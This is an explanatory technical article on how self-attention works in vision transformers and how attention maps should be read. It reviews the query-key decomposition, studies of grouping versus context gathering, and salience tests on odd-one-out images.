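# How to interpret self-attention maps in vision transformers

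## How a vision transformer computes attention

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and passes information between the vectors through self-attention. For each square, self-attention computes a set of weights over all the squares, then combines information from them in those proportions. Each weight corresponds to a place in the image, so people often draw the weights over the image as a coloured map to show what the model "looks at". Whether the map shows this depends on what the weights do inside the model.

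Self-attention came to vision from language. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the first transformer, a translation system that used attention alone to relate the words of a sentence. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the design to images with as few changes as they could. Their Vision Transformer, or ViT, comes in several sizes. ViT-B/16, the Base size with 16-pixel squares, has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. It remains a standard model to study, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) includes it among its models.

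### From pixels to tokens

ViT-B/16 divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels on a side. Each patch contains 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a patch token, also with 768 entries. The model places one more vector, the class token, before the patch tokens. The class token starts out identical for every image and doesn't correspond to any patch. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token, so anything in the image that affects the prediction has to reach that token through attention.

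Self-attention by itself ignores where a patch lies, so the model adds a learned position vector to each token. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left these vectors out, the accuracy of a simple classifier fitted to five labelled images per class of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 64.2% to 61.4%. Schemes that explicitly encode the two-dimensional grid did no better than plain learned vectors, apparently because the model learns the grid during training. Neighbouring patches end up with similar position vectors, as do patches in the same row or column. A patch in an attention map can therefore receive weight because of its position as well as its content.

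The class token is a convention inherited from language models. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the final patch tokens worked about as well as using a class token, once they changed the learning rate. A model that uses averaging has no class token, so you can't plot class-token attention for it.

### One query in one head

Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which do the same kind of computation with different learned numbers. A head multiplies every token by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors, of 64 entries each: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token meets the keys of all tokens, its own included, and the closeness of each match decides how much of the corresponding value the token receives. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues:

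Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the 197 queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the length of a query, here 64. The product QKᵀ is a 197 by 197 table of dot products. Dividing them by √d = 8 gives the query-key scores. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 in each row. Multiplying the weights by V gives a weighted sum of the values for each query.

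Suppose a query is compared with only three keys, and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for this query is 0.67 times the first value plus 0.24 times the second plus 0.09 times the third.

Raising all three scores by ten would leave the weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A weight of 0.67 therefore shows that a key matched better than the other two, but not that it matched well. If all three match equally badly, each still gets a third. A query must distribute its full weight even when no key is relevant, and the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this constraint as a widely discussed cause of attention piling up on uninformative tokens.

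A large weight also does not always mean a large contribution. Suppose the first value vector in the example is a tenth as long as the second. The first patch then adds a vector of length 0.067 and the second adds one of length 0.24, although a map of the weights would show the first as nearly three times as strong.

Dividing by √d keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. If the entries of queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, a dot product over 64 entries would have variance 64, so its typical size would be 8. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first key would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that a softmax this sharp makes the gradients too small for training to go well.

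The dot product of a query and a key only partly measures how alike two patches are, because queries and keys come from different matrices. For tokens x and y, the score before scaling is xᵀWqᵀWky, where Wq produces the queries and Wk the keys. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* that the score depends on these matrices only through their product, WqᵀWk. If Wq and Wk were the same, the head would compare both tokens through one projection, and patches with similar content would tend to score highly with each other. But training may equally produce a pair of matrices that matches wheels with road. Attention can also be one-sided: a wheel patch can put most of its weight on the road while the road patch puts almost none on the wheel.

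### Heads, layers and everything the weights leave out

The twelve heads of a layer run in parallel. Each returns 64 numbers per token, and the model joins these into 768 numbers and mixes them with another learned matrix to produce the attention output. Vaswani and colleagues preferred several heads to one because separate heads can pick up different relations at the same time, while a single head has to average over everything it takes in.

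A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 attention matrices for one photograph, each 197 by 197, for a total of about 5.6 million weights. Each row holds the weights for one query, so there are 28,368 possible maps, and a published figure shows only a handful. These maps can differ a great deal. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance between a query and the places its weight fell on, using 128 images. In the lower layers of the model they examined, some heads spread their weight over much of the image, while others kept it close to the query. In the second half of the network, most heads spread it widely. To interpret a map, a reader therefore needs a caption that names the query, the head and the layer.

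After attention comes a residual connection, which adds the attention output to the token instead of replacing the token with it. A patch token keeps its old content even where the head gave no weight to the patch itself. Next, a feed-forward module handles each token separately. It expands the 768 entries to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, shrinks them back to 768, and again adds the result to the token. With z for the tokens entering a layer and LN for a normalisation step, the whole layer is:

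z′ = z + attention output of LN(z)

next z = z′ + feed-forward of LN(z′)

The feed-forward module does not move information between patches, and attention maps do not show what it does, although it holds two thirds of the parameters in the layer's large weight matrices.

Attention maps from later layers are also harder to interpret because tokens mix information as they pass through the model's twelve layers. The token for the top-left patch describes only that patch when it enters the first layer, but by the tenth it contains information from all over the image. A map from the tenth layer still shows that token's weight on the top-left square.

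Newer models keep the same formula but change some details. The *DINOv3* (2025) models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters, encode patch positions within the attention operation, using a term that depends on where two patches lie relative to each other. They also add registers, which are extra tokens with no image content. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) uses the ViT-B/16 version and describes its output as the class token, the registers and the patch tokens. For a 224-pixel image, the attention matrices are therefore larger than the 197 by 197 they would be without registers.

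### How training fills in the matrices

Training determines Wq, Wk and the value matrix, which the formula does not specify. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mainly used supervised training, which adjusts the network until the class token yields the dataset's label for the image.

DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), learns without labels. A student network receives large and small crops of an image and is trained to match the output of a teacher network, which is a running average of the student and receives only the large crops. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), learns from 400 million images paired with text. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together to produce similar outputs for matching pairs and dissimilar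 outputs for mismatched pairs.

Masked reconstruction hides part of the image and trains the model to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides about 75% of the patches. The encoder receives only the visible patches, and a small decoder reconstructs the missing pixels. *SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead replaces each hidden patch with a learned placeholder, sends placeholders and visible patches through the encoder together, and predicts the pixels with a single linear layer.

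Predicting labels requires the tokens to summarize the whole image, while reconstruction requires each masked position to recover its own local detail. Identical architectures may therefore learn different attention patterns under the two objectives, and a finding about "vision transformers" may apply only to models trained in one of these ways.

### Four pictures that pass for attention maps

The most familiar attention map shows the class token's weights. To make it, researchers take the class token's row from one head's attention matrix, remove the token's weight on itself, and arrange the other 196 weights in the 14 by 14 grid of image patches. Caron and colleagues drew such maps for the heads of DINO's last layer. They kept the name "class token" although DINO's training doesn't tie the token to a label.

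A patch can also serve as the query. Pan and colleagues use "attention map" to mean the softmax weights of one token in one head. *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) marks a patch on a person's body with a red dot and shows the attention from that patch in DINOv3's last block. The map changes if the dot moves to another patch.

In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) use "attention map" to mean a single channel of the attention output, before the residual connection adds it to the tokens. ViT-B/16 has 768 such channels. On a map of weights, the colour of a square shows how much that patch contributed to one chosen query, whereas on a map of the output it shows what the patch itself received, with every patch acting as a query at once. The output values can be negative and need not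 sum to a fixed total. Mehrani and Tsotsos chose the output because it changes the tokens and so affects later layers. This is a sound reason, but their measurements therefore concern a different quantity from those of Pan and colleagues.

An affinity map compares one patch's features with those of every other patch, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It uses no softmax or attention weights. *DINOv3* used such maps to track the quality of patch features and found that the maps grew noisier as training went on. An affinity map can look just like a patch's attention map, since both tend to show a glow around a marked point, but two patches with nearly identical features may give each other very little attention weight.

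Dosovitskiy and colleagues made the "attention maps" in the original ViT paper by averaging the weights over heads and multiplying the matrices of successive layers. This is already a way of building a heat map, so the maps fit none of the descriptions above.

Papers use "attention score" for three different quantities. Pan and colleagues use it for the dot product of a query and a key, before the softmax. Su and colleagues use it for the softmax weights and call the numbers before the softmax "affinity scores". Mehrani and Tsotsos use it for the result of the whole formula, including the values. A sentence such as "the background has a high attention score" can therefore be true in one paper and false in another about the same model and image. Calling the three quantities the query-key score, attention weight and attention output, respectively, avoids this ambiguity.

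### Selection, grouping or context

The word "attention" suggests that some regions get priority in further processing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues read their maps this way when they reported that the model attends to regions "semantically relevant for classification". If they are right, high weights should fall on the object that decides the label, and on much the same regions whichever patch is the query. An item that stands out from its surroundings should get more weight than its neighbours. Hiding the regions with high weights should also change the prediction more than hiding others.

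In people, visual attention is a set of mechanisms that restrict processing to parts of a scene, because processing the whole scene in full would be intractable. Salience guides attention bottom-up, goals and expectations guide it top-down, and its focus moves. Perceptual grouping is a different process that joins parts with a shared feature, such as colour or orientation, into wholes and separates figures from background. When one red apple lies among green ones, grouping puts the green apples together, while attention goes to the red one. The two processes interact, and Mehrani and Tsotsos cite experiments in which attention affects what people see as figure and what they see as ground.

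Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that attention in a vision transformer can be compared only with the salience-driven component of human attention, because its signals run one way, from input to output. Within a single pass, a goal formed in a late layer cannot redirect an earlier one. ViT also saves no computation on tokens that receive little attention, since every layer puts all 197 tokens through the same computation.

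Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that attention groups patches with similar features. If so, the weights should depend on the query, with dog patches attending to other dog patches and grass patches to other grass patches. Tokens within a group should also grow more alike as each takes in the values of the others. A patch that stands out from its surroundings should get no special priority. Part of their argument rests on the attention formula, in which the dot product measures similarity. The separate query and key matrices weaken this argument, because a head can match quite dissimilar patches if their projections are similar. Whether trained heads do this is an empirical question.

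Pan and colleagues contrast grouping with a third possibility, that a token gathers context from tokens unlike itself. A word can mean different things in different sentences, and a language model has to use the surrounding words to tell which meaning applies. By analogy, a patch showing a dog should give substantial weight to patches showing the leash, the owner or the lawn, and heads should match query features with different key features.

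These readings can all be true of the same model, since different heads in a 144-head model can behave differently. Some evidence fits all of them. If a class-token map highlights a dog, the class token may be selecting the dog, but it may also have come to resemble the dog patches, or be collecting information from wherever in the image it is available. Patch queries distinguish the readings better because each patch has a known location in the image, so one can measure how much of its attention weight falls on its own object, on other objects and on the background.

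## Whether patches attend to similar patches or to their context

If M stands for the learned product WqᵀWk, the query-key score of a query patch x with a key patch y is, apart from the fixed division by √d,

xᵀMy

Whether a head matches similar patches or different ones therefore depends on M.

### Wheels and roads in two dimensions

Suppose each token has two entries and an image has two patches, a wheel (1, 0) and a road (0, 1). Let M first be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The wheel then scores 1 with itself and 0 with the road. If we ignore the division by √d, the softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the wheel attends mostly to itself. The road likewise attends mostly to itself.

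If M instead swaps the two axes, the wheel scores 0 with itself and 1 with the road, so its weights reverse to 0.27 on the wheel and 0.73 on the road. This reversal comes only from the change in M, since the tokens are the same and their cosine similarity is still 0.

A third M, with a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere, makes the attention one-sided. The wheel's score for the road is 1, and all other scores are 0. The wheel still attends mostly to the road, but the road's two scores are equal, so it splits its weight evenly between the wheel and itself.

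The swapping matrix is symmetric, meaning that exchanging its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. Symmetry makes the score of x with y equal to the score of y with x, but it does not make similar patches attend to each other. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) reports that query-key matrices are more symmetric in encoder-only language models, such as BERT, than in decoder-only ones. Vision transformers resemble the encoders because every patch can attend to every other, but even if M were perfectly symmetric, a wheel patch could attend mostly to the road.

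### Splitting M into pairs of directions

In ViT-B/16, each head's M is a 768 by 768 table with 589,824 entries, far too many to inspect one by one. Pan and colleagues therefore used the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part, or singular mode, consists of a query direction u, a key direction v and a strength σ, the singular value. Since queries and keys have 64 entries, at most 64 modes have a strength above zero. The query directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the key directions, but a mode's u and v can lie at any angle to each other. The score then becomes

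xᵀMy = σ₁(xᵀu₁)(v₁ᵀy) + σ₂(xᵀu₂)(v₂ᵀy) + …

If a query patch's token has a projection of 2 onto u and a key patch's token has a projection of 3 onto v, a mode with σ = 0.5 adds 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to their score. Projections of −2 and −3 would add the same amount, so every mode also links the opposite of u to the opposite of v. When σ is large, a small change in a token can change the score a lot, which an attacker can exploit.

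When the cosine between u and v is 1, the mode matches a feature in the query patch with the same feature in the key patch. When the cosine is 0, the mode matches it with an unrelated feature, and when the cosine is −1, with the opposite feature. Every mode of the identity matrix has cosine 1. The swapping matrix splits into two modes, both with cosine 0. One matches wheel queries with road keys, and the other matches road queries with wheel keys.

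Inspecting Wq and Wk separately would be less informative because their individual entries are partly arbitrary. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and applying the compensating change to the keys can alter both matrices without altering any attention score. Pan and colleagues point out that the singular modes also stay the same, because M does not change.

M leaves out the constant bias vectors that many transformers add to the queries and keys. Pan and colleagues omitted them because they do not depend on the input. But multiplying out the full expression gives a term that combines the query bias with each key. This term varies between key patches but is the same for every query, so it can raise a patch's score with all queries at once, and none of M's modes would show this effect.

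### What the pairs match in a trained model

To find out what a mode responds to, Pan and colleagues ranked the ImageNet validation images by their largest projection on u times their largest projection on v, and selected the top eight. They coloured patches red where the token projected strongly on the query direction and cyan where it projected strongly on the key direction, so overlapping areas turned white.

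In the first layers, the directions usually corresponded to colours, textures or positions. Later layers had modes for object parts and whole objects. Four examples from a DINO model with 16-pixel patches show the range:

| Layer and head | What the query direction picks out | What the key direction picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, head 4 | An animal's face | Eyes, nose and mouth |
| Layer 7, head 2 | The lower part of a car | The upper part of the car and its wheels |
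| Layer 8, head 9 | A fish or another thing held in the hand | A person |
| Layer 10, head 9 | A kettle | The background around it |

Information flows from the key patches to the query patches. Pan and colleagues suggest that a fish token that attends to a person may gain the attribute of being held, and that a token for part of a car gains evidence that the whole car is there. The pictures show only that the head matches fish with people. What the fish token receives depends on the value matrix, which the decomposition does not include. The top eight images also show a mode at its most extreme. On an ordinary photograph, up to 63 other modes contribute to the same head's scores.

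Pan and colleagues also ran a second test that relied less on hand-picked examples, using ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. For each mode, they took the five images that activated it most. In each image they found the object with the strongest projection on u relative to its area, did the same for v, and checked whether the two objects matched. They matched more often in early layers than in late ones, though models varied considerably.

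### Alignment from the first layer to the last

For each layer, Pan and colleagues averaged the cosines of all modes, giving more weight to modes with larger singular values. The average was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. By this measure, heads in early layers mostly match features with themselves, and heads in later layers match them with other features.

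An average of 0 is harder to interpret than an average near 1, because a head with random query and key matrices would also score about 0. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of 0. The low value rules out a strong preference for similar tokens, but it does not by itself show that the head gathers useful context, which is why the interpretable pairs and the measurements on photographs matter.

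Opposite effects can also cancel in the weighted average, which equals the sum of M's diagonal entries divided by the sum of its singular values. For example, if a head matched half its features with themselves and half with their opposites, all equally strongly, the average would be 0 even though no individual mode would be near 0.

High averages also need correcting because token vectors in transformers tend to share a common direction, which gives even patches from unrelated photographs a positive cosine similarity. Pan and colleagues measured this similarity between the central patches of different ImageNet images and subtracted it from the cosines of the modes. The downward trend remained, but the preference for similar tokens was weaker.

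### Where patches on an object put their weight

The decomposition concerns the model's stored weights. Pan and colleagues also measured attention on 2,001 photographs from the Odd-One-Out dataset, each showing one distinct object (the target) among a group of similar objects (the distractors). Mehrani and Tsotsos had used the same photographs to test for salience in the attention output, whereas Pan and colleagues examined the attention weights of individual patches.

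They tested 16 models from six families: the original ViT, CLIP, DINO, SimMIM, DeiT and I-JEPA. DeiT learns partly from a teacher model's outputs, and I-JEPA learns without labels by predicting internal representations of hidden image regions. In every photograph, they chose one patch on the target and one on a distractor. For each patch, head and layer, they added up the attention weight on the same kind of object, on the other kind and on the background.

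In most models, patches in early layers gave the largest share of their attention to their own kind of object. In deeper layers, they attended more to other objects and the background, until this context received at least as much attention as similar objects. The pattern was clearest in models trained to classify. If attention only grouped similar patches, the same kind of object should have kept the largest share in every layer.

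The shares have two limitations. For a patch on a distractor, the measure counts all the distractors as the "same object", so weight that moves from one green apple to another still counts as staying on the same object. The shares also don't account for area. If the target covers 5% of a photograph and the background 70%, a head that spread its weight evenly would put 5% of the target patch's weight on the target and 70% on the background. Late heads tend to spread their weight widely, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues found, so part of the apparent shift to context may be attention becoming more even. But area doesn't affect the cosines, which also decline, so this probably doesn't explain the whole shift.

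Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, found a similar order with simpler images. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. Each object lay within four patches, so they could track its attention precisely. Using 1,000 images, they plotted the head in each layer with the largest share of each kind of attention. Attention within the same object peaked in layer 3, and attention to the other object peaked in layer 6. After layer 6, nearly all the weight from object patches went to the background.

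In a harder task, the model saw two pairs of objects and had to judge whether both pairs matched or both differed. Attention within the object peaked first, then attention to its partner, to the other pair, and finally to the background. Fine-tuning may have produced some of this order, because the tasks require comparing objects. But training on the task alone was not enough, since a ViT trained on the simpler task from random weights developed almost no heads that kept attention within objects.

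Lepori and colleagues suspect that some background patches had come to act like registers, holding information about the objects. If so, attention to the background would retrieve that information rather than details of the surrounding scene. The same could be true of some of the background attention in the Odd-One-Out photographs, since the share of attention on the background doesn't show what those patches contain.

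### Models that return to similar patches

Pan and colleagues found that the downward trend in average cosine reversed in the last few layers of SimMIM before fine-tuning, the DINO and DeiT models, and the largest ViTs. SimMIM was also an exception in the test with photographs, where patches in its later layers put more weight on the same kind of object.

After fine-tuning on ImageNet classification, SimMIM lost both features. Its cosines declined towards the last layers, as in most classifiers, and the late increase in same-object attention disappeared. The two versions of the model had the same architecture and pretraining, and differed only in the additional training on labels.

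Pan and colleagues hypothesise that the training objective may shape the last layers most because they are closest to the training target. They suggest that reconstructing hidden patches may require tokens to be consistent with one another, which favours attention to similar tokens, while classification requires information from different aspects of the scene. SimMIM's change after fine-tuning supports this account, but it is a single case. Most of the exceptions involve self-supervised training or distillation (training on a teacher model's outputs). Neither explains why the largest ViTs are also exceptions, and size may have its own effect.

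DINO's attention to objects may also have a different source. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) describes DINO models in which even background patches attended mainly to the foreground object. The paper suggests this may happen because DINO learns to give matching outputs for different crops of an image, and the crops tend to share the main object. In such a model, dog patches and grass patches both attend to the dog, which fits selection better than grouping. The Odd-One-Out test could not distinguish selection from grouping because it used no background patches as queries.

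The results of Lepori and colleagues do not differ consistently by training objective either. They found the shift from attention within objects to attention between objects in CLIP, ImageNet classifiers and DINOv2, a self-supervised successor to DINO. They did not find it in the original DINO after fine-tuning on the task with two pairs.

### Later decompositions

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies singular value decomposition to a supervised ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model with registers, and finds that both follow the general trend, with query and key directions well aligned in early layers and nearly perpendicular in late ones. Pan's group saw a return to similar patches in the last layers of the original DINO. DINOv2 doesn't show this, so the return is probably not a general result of self-supervised training.

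The paper is less clear about how the two models differ. Its main text describes high alignment in the supervised ViT and lower alignment in DINOv2, especially in the middle layers, but the caption of the corresponding plot describes negative cosines in the ViT and cosines near 0 in DINOv2. The evidence that alignment declines with depth is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the two models.

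The study also separates position from content, which the cosine alone cannot do. A mode that matches a patch with its neighbours because they have similar position vectors can have a cosine near 1, even if the patches look nothing alike. Using 5,000 ImageNet images, the method splits each token into three parts:

token = overall average + average effect of its position + content

The overall average is taken over all images and positions. The effect of position is the difference between the average token at one place in the grid and this overall average. Content is what remains of a particular image's token after subtracting both. To check this split, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers to recover a patch's position. The classifiers succeeded almost perfectly on full tokens from early layers but did no better than chance on the content part.

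Since each token is a sum of these parts, its attention score with another token expands into products of them. Content-content and content-position matches accounted for most of the interaction strength in both models, and content-position matches were stronger in DINOv2. Many individual modes specialised in one kind of match, so a head that gathers context by what a patch shows can coexist with one that relies mainly on where the patch is.

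Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, raise a problem with ranking modes by singular value alone. Suppose every patch in an image has the same projection on a mode's key direction. The mode then adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and the softmax cancels it. Even an enormous singular value would have no effect on the attention weights. Sanyal and colleagues therefore multiply the singular value by a measure of how much real tokens vary along the two directions:

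importance = σ × √(variance along u × variance along v)

The importance is zero if the variance on either side is zero. The researchers applied this score to seven transformers, including ViT-B/16 and Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows. For image classification, they found the most unused capacity in the early to middle layers. These include the layers where Pan's average cosine is highest, so some of the modes included in that average may have little effect on real images. In the analysis of DINOv2, modes with small singular values increasingly carried content in deeper layers. An average based on the importance score could therefore decline either more or less steeply than the one Pan's group reported.

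The method applies less directly to newer models that use rotary position embeddings, such as DINOv3. These embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the score between two patches varies with the offset between them. A single M therefore no longer describes the scores exactly, and Sanyal and colleagues treat its decomposition as an approximation in such models.

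Which patches a token attends to also does not determine how much the token changes. A token can put most of its attention weight on context and still change very little, because the residual connection preserves its old content. In the supervised ViT, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found that the content part of the tokens stayed highly correlated between early and late layers. The paper interprets this as local refinement, in which an eye patch becomes a better description of an eye without taking in much of the face. The content of DINOv2's tokens changed more, although *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that its late layers increasingly group patches by object class, which is a change towards similarity.

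## Tests of grouping and of salience in the attention output

The attention output shows what a layer changes in the tokens more directly than the attention weights do. *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* reports measurements of this output in 11 trained models. Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that "attention" is the wrong name for the operation, for two theoretical reasons. They argue that its formula is one step of relaxation labelling, an older procedure that can group similar parts of an image, and that a network whose signals only run forwards lacks the feedback that human attention uses. They then test for grouping in synthetic patterns and for salience in images with one odd item.

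### One step of relaxation labelling

Relaxation labelling is a method for interpreting many parts of an image together. Each part starts with a probability for every label it might have, and the algorithm revises these probabilities using the labels of neighbouring parts. A compatibility function specifies how well any two labels go together.

Suppose a faint mark could be part of an edge or noise, each with probability 0.5. Each of its two neighbours is an edge with probability 0.9 and noise with probability 0.1. If identical labels have compatibility 1 and different labels 0, the neighbours give "edge" a support of 0.9 and "noise" a support of 0.1. One version of the procedure multiplies each probability by its support and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the mark's probability of being an edge to 0.9. The procedure repeats this for every part until the labels stop changing.

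Steven Zucker, a computer vision researcher, described a "Gestalt-like similarity grouping process" of this kind in 1978. Gestalt psychologists had identified similarity, closeness and alignment as cues for perceptual grouping. Mehrani and Tsotsos map Zucker's process onto the transformer. Each token is a part of the image, its features act as its label, and the dot product of query and key is the compatibility function. In ViT, every other patch counts as a neighbour. The residual connection then updates each token, shifting it towards the tokens most compatible with it.

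Zucker distinguished horizontal processes, which link different places at one level of abstraction, from vertical ones, which link different levels at one place. Self-attention fits only the horizontal kind. It also performs a single iteration per layer, whereas relaxation labelling normally needs several to reach a consistent result. Hummel and Zucker defined this consistency mathematically in a 1983 theory, which Zhuang, Haralick and Joo build on in *A Simplex Like Algorithm for Relaxation Labeling Process*. A transformer has no comparable end state, because each layer applies its own learned matrices.

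The comparison with relaxation labelling is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that attention groups similar patches. Compatible labels can be quite different, so "boat" may support "water" more than it supports another "boat". A head that gathers context by matching wheels with roads would still fit relaxation labelling.

The value matrix is another difficulty, because the same attention weights can make tokens more similar or less similar depending on it. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026), a paper on language models, interprets self-attention as one step of mean shift, a clustering method that moves each point to a weighted average of the points around it, but this interpretation holds only if one ignores the value projection. Suppose a wheel token is (1, 0) and a road token is (0, 1), and each gives itself a weight of 0.73 and the other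 0.27. If the values are the tokens themselves, adding the attention output to each token produces (1.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 1.73), and the cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.3. If the value matrix reverses the sign of every entry, the results are (0.27, −0.27) and (−0.27, 0.27), which point in opposite directions.

Grouping and self-attention can still be closely related. *Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) describes a model that repeatedly assigns patches to randomly sampled group tokens by similarity. The paper argues that self-attention could be a special case of this procedure, in which patches exchange information through the group tokens.

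### Measuring grouping with rows of shapes

In the first experiment, Mehrani and Tsotsos generated images with four rows of small figures. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature: hue, saturation, lightness, shape, orientation or size. They made 100 images per feature in each of three versions, for a total of 1,800. In the first version, every figure fitted inside a single 16-pixel patch. In the second, the figures fitted 32-pixel squares centred on patches, and in the third, they fitted 37-pixel squares placed without regard to the patch grid.

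The 11 models came from five families: the original ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin and CvT. BEiT learns by filling in masked parts of images, though two of its three versions were also trained on labels. CvT combines self-attention with convolution, which applies the same small filter across the image.

Mehrani and Tsotsos rescaled each channel of the attention output to run from 0 to 1. They then averaged it over the figures of the first group (A₁), the figures of the second group (A₂) and the background (A_b), and calculated two numbers:

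grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

figure-background ratio = max(A₁/A_b, A₂/A_b)

If a channel averages 0.6 on red figures, 0.2 on green ones and 0.3 on the background, its grouping index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and its figure-background ratio is 2. The researchers left out channels in which both groups averaged 0. For the ratio, they also left out channels with a background average of 0. They then averaged over the remaining channels to get the layer's score.

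In ViT-B/16, the grouping index was above 0.2 in every layer for every feature. For a single channel, an index of 0.2 means that one group's average is 1.5 times the other's. The index changed little with depth, except that for hue it exceeded 0.6 in the first layer. The other models also scored clearly above 0, except in the first layer of the BEiT models and of one Swin model, and in the last layer of both CvT models. In the base-size DeiT, all three versions of the images gave similar results, so the alignment of figures with patches doesn't seem to explain the scores.

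The figure-background ratio was above 1 throughout ViT-B/16 but fell steeply with depth. Mehrani and Tsotsos interpret the drop as a sign that figure and background tokens become mixed in later layers. Swin and CvT, which adapt the transformer specifically to vision, had low ratios throughout.

A ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence that attention favours the figures, because the formula takes the larger of two ratios. If one group averages 0.6, the other 0.4 and the background 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 even though figures and background have the same average. The ratio's fall with depth is more informative. It fits the finding that patches in later layers put more weight on the background, and it means any grouping in these layers separates figure from ground poorly.

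### Four kinds of attention and one index

The grouping index measures whether two groups receive different outputs, which can happen without any grouping. Consider a channel whose value is 1 for red patches and 0 for green ones. The index then depends on where the patches attend:

| Each figure patch attends to | Output on red figures | Output on green figures | Grouping index |
|---|---|---|---|
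| Figures of its own colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Itself only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Figures of the other colour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All figures equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A head that attends to patches of the same colour scores no higher than one that attends to patches of the other colour. A head in which each patch attends only to itself also gets the same score, even though it moves no information between patches. The high score for hue in the first layer of ViT-B/16 could therefore come from colour-selective value vectors rather than from attention between similar patches.

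Computing the index for the tokens entering each attention module could have separated these possibilities, as could rerunning the model with every patch attending only to itself. An untrained network would give a baseline for the index, which even random differences raise above 0 because it uses an absolute difference. The main text of Mehrani and Tsotsos reports none of these controls for this experiment. The result does rule out every head spreading its attention evenly over the whole image, because all patches would then receive the same output.

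Later papers sometimes overstate the study's finding. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) credits the study with showing that "attention weights" perform some perceptual grouping, but the experiment didn't measure the weights.

Measuring weights would exclude some of the alternatives in the table, but it wouldn't show what kind of grouping takes place. *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (2026) shows an encoder head in a masked autoencoder where a query patch attends to separate regions along an implied line. The paper describes this as consistent with grouping by good continuation, the Gestalt tendency to see aligned pieces as one contour, but notes that the head might simply match patches with the same orientation and appearance, and that the map doesn't show whether these links help the model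 complete the line.

### Looking for the odd item

Attention that groups patches might also prioritize salient ones. To test this, Mehrani and Tsotsos used singleton detection, the task of finding the one item that differs from the rest. People find this item almost immediately if the difference is large enough, no matter how many other items surround it.

The images came from *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?* (Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues, 2020), which Tsotsos also co-wrote. One set contains 2,514 synthetic images, each a 7 by 7 grid of items shifted slightly out of line to discourage perceptual grouping. The target differs from the other items in colour, orientation or size. The other set contains the 2,001 photographs that Pan and colleagues later used to measure attention weights.

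For each layer, Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged all channels of the attention output into a single salience map. On the synthetic images, an algorithm simulated a series of fixations. It started at the highest point of the map, checked whether the target was there, and if not, masked a small circle around the point before moving to the next highest. The fewer fixations it took to find the target, the more salient the target was in the map.

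For ViT-B/16, random search would find 6% of targets within 15 fixations, 10% within 25, 20% within 50 and 40% within 100. This is about 0.4% per fixation, roughly the share of the image that one mask covers. In most layers, the maps made from the attention output did worse than random search. Detection was best in early layers and then declined, and colour targets were easier to find than size or orientation targets. In the last layer, most of the other models also failed to beat chance.

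If a map ranked the 49 items above the empty background without distinguishing the odd one, about 50 fixations would be enough to find nearly every target. Scores below chance at 100 fixations therefore suggest that the highest points often lay on the background, which agrees with the low figure-background ratios in late layers.

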